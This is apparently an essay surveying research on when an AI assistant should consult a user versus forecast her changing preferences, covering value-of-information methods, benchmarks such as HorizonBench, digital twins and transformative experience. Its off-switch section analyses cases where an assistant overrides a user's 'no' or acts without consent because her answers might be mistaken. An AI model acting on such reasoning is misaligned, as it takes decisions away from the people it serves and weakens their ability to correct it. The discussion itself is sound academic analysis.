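REVOIR gives a language model a list of guesses about what the user wants, has it simulate the user's answers to possible questions, and asks a question only if asking scores higher than acting without it. In simulated cooking tasks, where the user has hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of those preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked.

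In a separate test on ambiguous questions, the simulated user could sometimes correct a wrong answer afterwards. REVOIR then asked fewer questions, because a correction gives much the same information as an answer. All the other methods asked more. Ruth's assistant could similarly book a hotel that allows free cancellation, tell her, and let her object. This gives her a veto instead of consulting her first, so it saves her a question only if she reads the message.

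Without such a method, language models are poor at judging which questions matter. Tang and colleagues, who wrote the sweet-factory example, tested four 2026 models on 43 planning tasks in which a simulated person, modelled on real participants, held facts missing from the records. In one task, the best plan changed because a driver's vehicle had to be back by 10:00, but not because another vehicle had to be back by 10:40, though that sounded just as important. Three of the models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the comparable facts that didn't, while the fourth asked almost nothing.

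Asking more questions did not solve the problem. On one set of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four, asked about eleven questions per task and still learned only 37 percent of what mattered. It planned almost perfectly when given every hidden fact at the start, so a model can be very good at using answers but bad at working out which ones it needs. Most of these facts concerned circumstances such as breakdowns and deadlines, and only 9 percent changed what the plan should aim for, so the result applies more to questions about context than to questions about tastes.

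### Checking the forecast against new answers

These calculations all rely on the assistant's estimate of its own uncertainty. If it believes that the variance in Ruth's case grows by 5 a month when it really grows by 25, it will wait fourteen months to ask again, thinking that the question has only just become worth 0.5. By then the question is actually worth about 3.6. The assistant can't discover the error by checking its forecast, because the forecast uses the same wrong growth rate.

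Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider how uncertain a designer should make a robot about its user. They find that the robot does the most good when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, and an underconfident one is of little use because it keeps handing decisions back to the user.

Some evidence suggests that language models' confidence can be misplaced. Dong and colleagues asked models for probabilities and compared their top guesses with the truth. The probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing which animal someone had in mind, but less so for medical diagnosis. In a game that mixed the two tasks, their method usually beat hand-tuned rules. At the highest penalty for asking a question, though, it scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked scored zero. An assistant that valued its questions correctly would not expect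 to do worse than by staying silent, so this one probably overestimated their value.

Ruth may expose some errors by cancelling the hotel or complaining about it at breakfast. But if she stays where the assistant has put her, it does not learn whether she would have preferred to be somewhere else. To find out, it has to ask her or let her choose.

The assistant also has to ask about some preferences it can forecast with high confidence. Under the value-of-information rule, it asks only when its forecast is uncertain, so it never checks the forecasts that are confident but wrong. A proper test would pick some of the confident forecasts at random and compare them with Ruth's answers. Thirty such questions would be informative, because if the forecasts were right only 90 percent of the time, the chance that all thirty would be correct is about 4 percent. Thirty questions are a lot for one traveller,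 but a company that uses the same drift model for many people could spread the questions among them, as long as those people were similar enough for one person's answers to test forecasts about another. The company would have to repeat the test from time to time, since the way people change may itself change.

Tang and colleagues tried using another model in place of the person who answers the planner's questions. In 43 percent of their replies to a wrong plan, real participants left out the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong. A language model playing the same part left it out in 7 percent. The researchers then used 79 sessions with 19 people to build a better simulation, which left it out in 48 percent. They needed real people's answers both to make the simulation realistic and to check that it had improved.

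### Agents that do not value learning or deferring

Good's theorem applies to a particular kind of agent, and an AI may not be that kind. Neth argues that the case for the off-switch game therefore fails for two reasons: an AI might not value learning what people want, and even if it does, it might not defer to them.

Good assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Some designers may prefer an AI that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do. Neth points out that such an AI may turn down free information because it gives more weight to the chance that the evidence will mislead it. An AI that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can have the same problem, as *Can free evidence be bad?* discusses. Exact updating also takes too much computation to be practical in general, and an AI that sees any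 chance that it will update wrongly should refuse to learn in some situation.

Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which looking hurts even an agent that follows Good's rules. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows the direction to three neighbouring numbers, with the true one in the middle, but the person looking cannot tell which three they are. She can buy a bet on odd or a bet on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. If the hand points to 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so she bets on even and loses. She bets wrongly in the same way at every other position, so she would do better not to look. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can work like this. If it can, the problem is more of a concern for an assistant that guesses Ruth's mood from her tone of voice than for one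 that gets a typed yes or no.

Neth's other objection requires only that a person's answers are sometimes wrong. The assistant may mishear Ruth, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. For the range from −10 to 90, if her answer is the opposite of what she prefers with probability ε, deferring to her is worth 40.5 − 41ε, while booking at once is worth 40. Once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent, the assistant does better by booking without her consent. This limit is very different for the other ranges.

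| Range of the hotel's worth to Ruth | Value of a reliable answer | Error rate above which deferring is worse than booking |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 8 | 31% |
| −5 to 25 | 0.42 | 3.8% |
| −10 to 90 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 5 to 25 | 0 | 0% |

Narrowing the forecast from the first range to the second leaves the average at 10 but cuts the tolerable error rate from 31 percent to under 4. A better drift model therefore lowers both the value of Ruth's answers to the assistant and the rate of mistakes it will tolerate from her. As the forecast approaches certainty, the result is fully updated deference, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also derives for people who sometimes err.

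Deferring to Ruth also differs here from learning from her, because an assistant that defers does what she says, while one that only learns from her answer may do something else. Suppose ε is 2 percent and she says no to the hotel. The probability that she really wants it falls from 90 percent to about 16 percent, but she stands to gain 45 on average if she does and to lose only 5 if she doesn't, so the learning assistant books it anyway. Ruth has no say in the booking, since neither answer would change it, and the question is therefore worth nothing, which is consistent with Good's theorem.

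Neth accepts that this can be reasonable if the assistant's starting beliefs about Ruth are reasonable. But he objects that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and choosing the right starting beliefs is presumably just as hard. He also thinks misleading answers are too common to dismiss as a technicality.

The assistant could ask Ruth whether she is sure. If her mistakes are independent, a second no cuts the probability that she wants the hotel to about 0.4 percent, and the assistant gives up the booking. Asking again works well if a bad phone line might have garbled her answer, but not if the assistant suspects her of deceiving herself. The same self-deception would explain the second no as easily as the first, so she could keep refusing without ever changing the assistant's mind.

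## How well current models forecast changed preferences

*HorizonBench* tests language models on much the same task that a drift model faces. Its simulated users mention life events but not their new preferences. To make the simulation realistic, the researchers first measured how often events change real people's preferences.

### How often events change what people want

The researchers surveyed 160 participants seven times, about two weeks apart. In each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, listed six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated each on a seven-point scale. Two weeks later, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

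The researchers had complete ratings for 470 events that had happened or were under way. For 17.5 percent of these events, two to five of the six ratings changed by at least three points. Those ratings changed by 3.6 points on average, enough to turn a liking into a dislike. How often preferences appear to change depends heavily on how large a change must be to count.

| Smallest move that counts | Share of events after which two to five ratings moved that far |
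|---|---|
| 1 point | 70% |
| 2 points | 46% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 7% |

A rating can move by a point because someone is tired or reads the scale differently that day, so the top row probably includes many chance changes. The three-point row may include some too. If each rating had a 5 percent chance of moving three points in two weeks even when nothing happened, about 3 percent of events would seem to have changed several preferences. If the chance were 10 percent, the figure would be 11 percent, which is most of the 17.5 percent. Ratings from people whose plans fell through would help show how many of the changes are due to chance, but the researchers left cancelled and delayed events out of their main estimate.

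If the estimate is accurate, an assistant that ignored such an event would miss a cluster of large changes less than one time in five. But after four such events, the chance that at least one had changed several preferences would be about 54 percent, assuming the events were independent.

Nearly all the participants were under 40, and about seven in eight worked in data annotation or AI training. They reported only on experiences they could plan two weeks ahead, which excludes most illnesses, bereavements and job losses.

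### Inferring a new preference from an event

The researchers used these estimates to set how often and how much the preferences of 360 simulated users would change. Language models then wrote six months of conversations between each user and an assistant, about 4,300 turns per user.

One of these users, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a break-up in September, she likes the assistant to comfort her with stories and gentle imagery. Then a fire damages her restaurant, her neighbours help rebuild it, and she wins a heritage award. By November she prefers step-by-step plans. In December, the night before a radio debate, she asks the assistant to boost her confidence, and a model has to pick the best of five replies. In one, the assistant invites her to picture a lone advocate walking to City Hall at dawn, which would have suited her in September. The correct reply lists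 three things for her to do the next day.

*HorizonBench* has 4,245 questions like this. The researchers tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 percent correctly, and ten scored below the 20 percent expected from random guessing. When a user's preference had changed, one of the four wrong replies matched the old preference, so it would account for 25 percent of errors if they were spread evenly. It accounted for more than that in all 25 models, with an average of 29.2 percent and a high of 37.8 percent.

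This pull towards the old preference is consistent but small, and it does not explain most of the errors. The models averaged 25.1 percent on preferences that had changed and 27.9 percent on those that had not, so they would have scored badly even if nobody had changed. Scores were low partly because each history is about as long as a 400-page book. The researchers also kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without seeing the history, which was fewer than one in ten candidates. This removed questions that a model could answer just by looking at the replies, but it also lowered scores, and average accuracy was about 12 points higher when only three of the five models had to fail. The best score of 52.8 percent therefore does not estimate how often an assistant would be right about an ordinary user.

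A smaller experiment on two newer models separates inferring a change from finding the relevant passage. For 200 questions, the researchers cut the history down to the conversations that showed the old preference, the one that mentioned the event, and any later ones that reflected the new preference. They then added one sentence in which the user stated her new preference.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
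|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Neither model did better with the shorter history, so finding the right passage was not the main obstacle. The extra sentence raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, which is a rough measure of what an answer from the user would have added. Line 4 of the argument therefore fails for these models, because the forecast did not contain the answer. But GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong after the user had stated her preference outright. Some of its errors must come from failing to pick the reply that suits a preference it has been given, and asking the user more questions would not fix those.

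Memory tools did not help either. A standard keyword search of the history found the conversation about the life event on 18.5 percent of questions, slightly less often than a random draw would have. Someone describing a fire does not mention how she likes an assistant to phrase its replies, so her description shares no keywords with the later question. The researchers also told the two newer models to take notes on the relevant conversations, recording any preference that had changed, and then to answer from those notes. The models' scores fell to 21.5 and 42.0 percent. An assistant that keeps short notes about Ruth could lose details it might later have used to infer a change in her preferences.

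On 60 questions, three annotators read the user's old preference and what she had said about the event, then chose her new preference from five options. The majority chose the intended one 87 percent of the time, and 83 percent of the time when the event was the only evidence, so these changes were usually predictable in principle. The annotators had an easier task than the models because the researchers told them which preference to consider and showed them only the relevant conversation. On the 42 questions where all three annotators chose the intended preference, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percent when given the full history.

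The changes were also easier to explain than those in real life. A language model invented each event together with the new preferences, and had to give a reason connecting them. Real people change in ways that are harder to infer from the event, as when Ruth, a new parent, wants to keep her night in Seattle. Few events in the benchmark would have led to such a preference, because each change had to make sense. *HorizonBench* is therefore good evidence that current models miss many changes that people would expect, but it doesn't show that most real changes are so predictable.

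### Predicting one person's later answers

Other researchers have tested forecasts on real people, using *digital twins*. A digital twin is a language model that uses one person's past answers to predict their other answers.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early results that looked strong. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 people. Twins based on interviews and surveys predicted answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, at 86 percent of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. Twins based only on demographic facts such as age and sex reached 74 percent. Twin-2K-500, a dataset released in 2025, contains more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Its twins were right 71.7 percent of the time, or about 88 percent of the rate at which people repeated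 their own answers. Both tests measured whether a twin could fill in answers it had not seen, which it might do well without being able to predict how someone would answer after their preferences changed.

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built digital personas of 500 people from answers those people gave before 2023, then compared the personas' predictions with the same people's answers in 2023. The answers came from the LISS panel, which has surveyed the same Dutch households repeatedly for years.

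| What the model knew about the person | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.8% | not tested | not tested |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 51.5% | 48.6% |
| Background facts and a summary of past answers | 52.1% | 52.8% | 49.7% |
| The same, plus past answers with similar wording | 52.9% | 53.6% | 51.0% |

The best digital twin was right about 54 percent of the time, less than six percentage points above a model given no information about the person. More than half of GPT-5.4's improvement came from background facts such as age and household composition, before it was given any past answers.

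The twins were better at reproducing the spread of answers across the whole sample. They came closest on family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity, where people's answers tend to be stable or to follow from their circumstances. They did worst on personality and on social life and leisure, which depend more on a person's own experience. They predicted individuals' answers best on questions that most people answered the same way, and for people who usually gave common answers.

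A twin is therefore most reliable where guessing the typical Dutch person's answer would also work fairly well. Jia and colleagues did not compare their twins with such a guess, because making one requires the answers the twins are meant to replace. So the 48 percent figure reflects a language model's guesses about strangers, and always choosing the most common answer might have done better.

The study also does not isolate preference change. A twin predicted a person's answers to the panel's recurring questionnaires using only their answers to one-off surveys on other subjects, without their earlier answers to the same questions. Some errors came from people changing, and others from missing information about them. Ruth's assistant would usually have her last answer to the same question, which is a large advantage if she has not changed.

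### Right on average and wrong about the person

Suppose 60 of 100 new parents want the morning flight. A system that predicts "morning" for 60 parents chosen at random gets the overall share exactly right, but its predictions are correct for only 52 of the 100 parents on average. Predicting "morning" for everyone is correct for 60 parents but greatly overstates the share who want that flight. Neither method identifies which parents are the exceptions, and an assistant booking for one parent needs that information.

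Wang and colleagues built a criterion on this distinction. They call it *statistical substitutability*, and it concerns how many human answers a study can do without. Suppose a full study would ask *N* people, and a cheaper one asks only *n* of them and fills the gap with twins. The twins can stand in for the missing people if the cheaper study gives a valid estimate that is at least as precise:

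Var(estimate from *n* people and twins) ≤ Var(estimate from *N* people).

The cheaper study averages the twins' predictions, uses the people who did answer to measure how far off the twins are, and subtracts that error. A twin that rates everything two points too high therefore does no harm. What helps is for twins to predict who will answer above or below the average of their group. If ρ is the correlation between people's actual departures from that average and the predicted ones, then even an unlimited supply of twins can remove at most a share ρ² of the variance. Twins can make up for the missing people only if

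ρ² > 1 − *n*/*N*.

If a study is 10 percent short of participants, ρ must be above about 0.32.

Wang and colleagues applied this to 12 classic experiments in Twin-2K-500. The median correlation was 0.03 and the highest was 0.26, which would reduce the number of participants needed by less than 7 percent. In the framing experiment, which tests whether people choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses, the twins' average effect was roughly right, at 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76 for the people. But the correlation was 0.003, so the twins' answers gave almost no information about who would depart from the average. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues then simulated studies that had recruited 90 percent of the people they needed. In all 500 repetitions of each experiment,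 the twins failed to make up the shortfall.

Those twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, and some of the experiments had little to do with the information the twins had about the participants. The researchers therefore added a test that should have favoured the twins. They had six models predict how negatively American Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, and a person's party is obviously relevant to that. GPT-5.4 had the best average correlation, 0.22, which corresponds to about 5 percent of the variation between people in the same group. It missed the human averages by 23 points, compared with 45 for GPT-4.1-mini. An error of 23 points is still large, because people overestimated the other side's hostility by only 24 to 38 points. Fuller descriptions of each person improved some models' predictions and made others' worse.

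These experiments do not measure change over time, but Ruth's assistant also needs information about her in particular. If it has only the information that most new parents want to be home by morning, it will assume Ruth does too. Her own answer is therefore more useful the more she differs from them.

### Change and noise

All these tests score a forecast against a person's answer, but people do not always give the same answer twice. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured this inconsistency for decisions about who should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons between two hypothetical patients, who differed in eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past drinking. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order so that participants would not recognise them. The 404 people who completed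 at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent when the two patients were hard to choose between.

Some of this is *noise*, meaning variation in answers that reflects no change in what a person prefers. Noise limits what any forecaster can achieve. Suppose a person has a settled preference on a yes-or-no question but gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. A perfect model of her preference would match her answers 90 percent of the time, and no improvement to the model would raise that figure unless it could also predict her slips. Two of her own answers would match only 82 percent of the time:

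0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

A forecast can therefore be more accurate than people are consistent with themselves, although researchers often use that consistency as the benchmark. People in Twin-2K-500 were about 82 percent consistent. If all their questions had been of this yes-or-no kind, the twins' 71.7 percent accuracy would be about 88 percent of the people's own consistency, but only 80 percent of the accuracy a perfect model could reach.

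Noise also lowers the value of information from a question, since the reply may be wrong. Error rates of 6 to 20 percent would be too high for deference to be worthwhile in three of the four hotel examples in the last section. Those examples probably exaggerate the problem, because they assume that Ruth is equally likely to answer wrongly whether she would love the hotel or barely tolerate it. Keswani and colleagues found that people waver most over close calls, where a wrong answer does the least harm. Choosing a hotel is also easier than deciding which of two patients gets a kidney, so Ruth's error rate would probably be lower.

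An assistant should give Ruth's old answers little weight if her preference has changed, since they would mislead it, but if she merely chose by mistake, they are still good evidence and it should average them with the new one. Suppose the assistant puts the chance that her preference has changed since the last trip at 2 percent, and she picks the flight she doesn't want 10 percent of the time. If she has always taken the morning flight and now picks the overnight one, the probability that her preference has changed rises only to 16 percent. A second overnight flight raises it to 62 percent and a third to 94 percent.

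A drift model makes Ruth's answers easier to interpret. If the assistant knows that her daughter has just left for university, and therefore estimates a 50 percent chance that her preferences have changed, a single overnight flight booking raises that estimate to 90 percent. With the forecast, the assistant can learn from one booking what would otherwise take three.

It is often impossible to tell from choices alone why someone has started choosing differently. Over the sessions, many of the kidney study's more consistent participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics. Whether to trust their early or later answers depends on whether they were getting tired or working out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that records of choices don't contain the reasons for such changes, and recommend asking people for their reasons as well. This is a problem for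 the claim that observing people can replace consulting them. An assistant that only observes Ruth's overnight bookings may not know that she made them because the morning flight was full, which she could easily tell it.

In the same study, Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on each participant's choices. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both shifted than for people who were stable in both. In three of four tests on the unstable group, the error rate also rose with time since training. A larger model might reduce these errors, but not those that come from people answering arbitrarily.

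In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same research idea twice on a scale from 0 to 10, typically about three weeks apart. The ratings were so variable that one person's score had to move by about 4.4 points before it was safe to call the change real. The average score moved by only 0.44 points, which could have been chance.

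They also tuned an AI system to the first round of ratings and used it to choose new ideas for the same people. Agreement with the first-round ratings improved, but the apparent gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for the change in how people rated the repeated idea. If Ruth's assistant judged its progress only by her satisfaction scores, it could likewise mistake a more generous mood for better bookings.

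Models add noise to simulated preferences. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), real people who answered the same questions ten days apart switched sides of the scale in 8.1 percent of cases. Most of the simulated respondents built on a Qwen model switched in 15 to 18 percent of cases, although nothing had happened to them in between. A new method reduced this to 7.4 percent. Without such a correction, a study of preference drift using these simulated respondents would find about twice as much switching as real people show.

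### Changes in whole populations

Averaging over many people removes most individual noise, so forecasts for a population should be easier. Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ChronoCulture* with surveys from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. They used 10,360 pairs of survey results, each comparing one country's answers to the same question in an earlier and a later year. They told a language model the country and the year, and it predicted the percentage of people who chose each answer.

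Some of the real changes were large. In Bangladesh, the share of people who thought army rule was a very bad way to govern fell from 70 percent in 1996 to 39 percent in 2018. The six models tended to give similar predictions for both years, and some often gave identical percentages. Where opinion had clearly moved, both of a model's predictions were closer to the real answers from the same year in 80 to 87 percent of cases, and each was closer to its own year's answers in only 9 to 15 percent. These results overstate the models' accuracy, because Saha and colleagues first excluded, for each model, the quarter of questions on which its knowledge of the country was weakest.

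When the predictions did differ, the models got the direction right more often for large changes than for small ones, but they captured a smaller share of the movement. For large changes in attitudes to family life, they got the direction right 82 to 94 percent of the time, but for democracy and social inequality the figure was only about 50 percent, no better than chance. On questions where opinion had hardly moved, they predicted a noticeable change about a third of the time. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), which places countries on a map of cultural values, has similar results. Its models usually moved countries in the right direction but not far enough, and they moved countries too far when those countries had barely changed.

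Telling the model which year to consider hardly helped on average, because it improved some predictions and worsened about as many. Naming the earlier year did help when opinion had changed a great deal. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found something similar for individuals. They built digital twins of people who had answered surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic, and gave the twins the date and recent events. One model's accuracy stayed between 76.5 and 77.0 percent regardless of what information it received about the time. People's answers may not have depended much on those events. But the models usually recognised the date and the events, so a twin can recognise a change of context without predicting answers more accurately.

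ChronoCulture's test is easier than forecasting in one respect, because all its surveys predate the models, which could have learned about the changes from text written afterwards. A drift model has to predict changes before anyone has written about them. But national opinion can also move without anybody changing their mind, as older people die and younger ones replace them. A model that misjudges such a shift may still be able to forecast how one person's preferences will change.

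### What better models might change

None of these general-purpose models is accurate enough to make an assistant's questions redundant. Even if a model chose the wrong flight for Ruth only a quarter of the time, and each mistake did 10 units of harm, asking her would prevent an average of 2.5 units of harm, five times the harm of interrupting her in the earlier example. The results are therefore evidence against line 3 of the argument as a description of present systems.

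These results are much weaker evidence against a future system. On HorizonBench, annotators inferred most of the changes that the models missed, so a model that could infer changes from events as well as people do would score much higher without any new information about the user. The two newer models, released around the same time, scored 35 points apart on the same 200 questions, so the task did not limit GPT-6 Astra to 28.5 percent. The benchmark's simulated histories also record the cause of every change, so they could serve as training data.

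Most of the models above had no special training in forecasting preference change, either. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) describes a model trained on successive waves of a survey to predict a group's next answers from its previous ones. It has the form of a drift model, though for groups instead of individuals. Poor results from a chatbot given only a date and a list of facts are weak evidence of how well this approach could work.

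Progress has been uneven, though. Zhang and Ma ran several newer models on Twin-2K-500, and their accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 71.7 percent for the original twins. One model reproduced 11 of 16 known biases in human judgement, while the others reproduced five to seven. Models can thus become more like people in general without getting much better at predicting a particular person. Noise may explain part of the plateau, but probably not all of it, since people's own consistency was ten points higher.

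These tests cannot measure residual uncertainty. When a model predicts the wrong answer, it may have overlooked evidence, or the evidence may not have settled the answer, and an accuracy score does not distinguish between the two. HorizonBench could separate them because its designers chose the right answers, but for that reason it cannot show how predictable real changes are. Its human ratings offer a better test. A forecaster could read each of the 160 participants' plans and their earlier ratings of six preferences, then try to predict their later ratings. If successive models kept improving but leveled off well below the accuracy that noise allows, that would be evidence that some of what people came to want was not yet in anything they had said.

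## Preferences that only experience reveals

A person who has never drunk a raspberry and avocado milkshake can still guess whether she would like one, because she knows how raspberries and avocados taste. In the discussion after L. A. Paul's 2014 talk *The Transformative Experience*, the neuroscientist Molly Crockett described an experiment with foods like this, in which people's brains seemed to combine their responses to the familiar ingredients. A drift model could make the same prediction from the person's existing tastes. It is harder to predict a *novel preference*, which the person does not yet have and which does not simply apply an existing taste to a new object.

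Some novel preferences depend on an experience. Nobody knows whether they like durian until they have eaten it, and many people find out what matters to them as parents only by becoming parents. Other preferences depend on an idea that nobody has had yet. For example, nobody could have preferred the train for its lower carbon emissions before scientists thought of the greenhouse effect. People may also create a preference by choosing, as when someone torn between two good careers commits to one. *Transformative Choices* (Chang, 2015) explores this possibility.

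It is not always clear which experiences are new to a person. This complicates forecasting preferences that depend on an experience, though they look like the easiest to forecast because other people may already have had the experience. Paul sorts experiences into natural kinds, so that someone who has eaten chocolate chip cookies knows roughly what the next one will be like. The psychologist David Pizarro asked her why the kind should be chocolate chip cookies and not baked goods in Connecticut. Paul gave no rule for separating one kind from another, but she later said that a person's previous experiences matter a great deal. For instance, someone who has worked in sewers may already have some idea of what durian is like.

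### Paul's argument

According to Paul, a philosopher at Yale, people usually make big decisions by imagining life with each option, judging how good it would be, and choosing the best. This method fails for an *epistemically transformative* experience, one that teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it. Someone who has never eaten durian, for example, cannot choose between durian and pineapple by asking which taste she prefers. Unlike in ordinary uncertainty, she knows which outcome she will get but not how much she will value it.

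A wrong choice of breakfast hardly matters. The stakes are higher when an experience is also *personally transformative*, meaning that it changes a person's core preferences. Paul's example is a single chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends have done it, and they say it is fabulous but that no human can understand what it is like. You can't imagine the life you would be choosing or be sure that you would still care about what you care about now.

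She thinks having a first child has the same structure. The parent's attachment to the child is what matters most about it, and this depends on what that particular child is like. In *Transformative experiences* (2015), an exchange with the psychologist Paul Bloom, she denies that babysitting or having nieces would give someone this knowledge in advance. She is undecided about whether having a second child is also transformative.

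On Paul's view, a person can rationally choose to have children because she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she will become, but not because she has imagined it and knows that she will like it.

Many critics think people can know more than this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects several of their arguments. Elizabeth Harman suggests that helping to bring up a much younger sibling gives some evidence of what parenthood is like. Nathaniel Sharadin notes that parenthood usually brings too little sleep and money, and that graduate students are familiar with both. Amy Kind argues that a person with a good imagination could imagine parenthood by building on the experience of babysitting. Paul replies to Harman that someone with close enough experience may already have gone through the transformation. That reply preserves Paul's definition,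 but it means that the birth of a first child does not transform everyone.

### What an outside predictor could know

A drift model only has to predict what Ruth will prefer, not imagine being her. Paul herself accepts that outsiders can sometimes make such predictions. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), she considers a man blind from birth who is thinking about an operation that would let him see. She could tell him that green will be his favourite colour, and he would still not know what green looks like. But if her prediction was right, an assistant could paint his bedroom green before he came home from hospital.

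Bykvist (2015), reviewing Paul's book *Transformative Experience*, objects that if an outcome's value to a person depends on how she will respond to it, then someone deciding whether to become a vampire needs to know only whether she will like being one, not what it is like. Other philosophers make the same point with the example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they cannot describe, and that evidence alone makes it reasonable to look.

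Richard Pettigrew spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he suggests that someone in his position could ask parents how much they value being parents and treat the answers as evidence of how much he would value it himself. He supposes that 10 percent of them value it at 10, 60 percent at 3 and 30 percent at −12. The average is −0.8, so if remaining childless is worth zero, he should not adopt, even though most of the parents in the example are glad to be parents.

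Paul objects that someone who decides this way lets "Big Data" determine his future instead of choosing for himself. Pettigrew answers that the person consults the figures because they are evidence about his own values, which is quite different from doing whatever most people do. Paul's objection is about how a person should decide, and it gives no reason to think the forecast would be wrong.

Differences between people are a bigger problem for the forecast. *Transformative Decision* (2018) quotes Paul's warning that experiences vary widely and that scientific findings do not predict how any one person will respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates a related argument by Sarah Moss with invented figures for childbirth. In its example, half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10 percent of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who plans to decline one would be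 wrong to put her own chance at 50 percent, and there may be many other such groups she has never thought about.

Pettigrew answers that the forecast can include this doubt. If he suspects that anxious people like him respond differently to parenthood, but does not know how differently, he can spread his probabilities more widely. The wider forecast reflects his uncertainty but is less useful. A model with detailed records might narrow it again. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) describes John Collins's proposal that a person could learn from earlier upheavals, such as a change of career, whether she tends to dislike new ways of life. An assistant that had watched Ruth move to a new city and change jobs could use the same kind of evidence. Current models are weak at this, since digital twins predict a group's average much better than they predict who will differ from it.

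Even with more data, the people in the records would not be a random sample. Paul and Healy point out in *Transformative Treatments* that researchers cannot assign people at random to have a child, so most of the records come from people who chose to have one. Suppose 95 percent of them love being parents, and nearly all had wanted children. That figure is a poor guide for a woman who has never wanted any, although a forecast of changed preferences would make the most difference to her. Most people like her stayed childless, so the records don't show how they would have felt as parents.

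Some of the uncertainty about a person's future preferences comes from not knowing their future circumstances. Pettigrew imagines adopting a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. He would come to value being the parent of whichever she seems to be. Before he meets her, even a perfect model of how he responds to children can only average over the children he might have. After a few years, the model can use information about Sophie herself.

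When nobody has had an experience, there are no records of it. The first people to receive cochlear implants, which give some deaf people a sense of hearing, could not ask earlier recipients whether they were glad to have one. A model could extrapolate from similar experiences, much as Paul's critics extrapolate from babysitting to parenthood, but nobody could tell how far to trust its predictions until some people had the new experience and were asked how their preferences had changed. So a model that predicts Ruth's preferences as a mother without asking her would still rely largely on what earlier mothers said when asked.

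### Asking before and asking afterwards

Paul's argument is awkward for defenders of human input. If Ruth cannot know before the birth what she will want afterwards, she cannot tell an assistant either. Asking her more often or more carefully during the pregnancy would not help.

Pettigrew's figures let us calculate the value of knowing in advance how he would value parenthood. With that information, he would adopt only if the value was 10 or 3, which is worth 2.8 on average, compared with zero for remaining childless. The information is therefore worth 2.8 to him, but he does not have it, so an assistant cannot get it by asking him. A better forecast could supply part of it. In this case, high residual uncertainty is a reason to improve the model, not to consult him beforehand.

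Before the birth, Ruth can report what she wants now, what she fears losing, and whether she wants to find out what motherhood is like. Afterwards, she can report her new preferences. The argument therefore supports consulting people after an experience, when their answers can correct the model's predictions. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project in which Paul and a colleague survey expectant parents before and after the birth, to see whether they feel they learned something they could not have learned without the experience. Researchers could also use the surveys to measure how well the parents, or a model, had predicted the change.

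Many transformative changes are gradual and have no obvious end point. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) counts growing from a ten-year-old into a thirty-year-old as a transformative experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how love can change people in the same way. Having coffee with a new acquaintance changes nobody's core preferences, and neither does the dinner that follows, but after several decades together a couple may want things that neither could have imagined at the start. An assistant that asks questions only after births, moves and other large events would miss such changes, so it would also have to ask from time to time when nothing seemed to have happened.

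### How badly people forecast their own tastes

People also make mistakes about experiences that they have had many times. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), argue that people understand which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They call this *projection bias*. In the simplest version of their model, if a person's state is *s*₁ now and will be *s*₂ later, she predicts that her later enjoyment of *c* will be

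(1 − α) · *u*(*c*, *s*₂) + α · *u*(*c*, *s*₁),

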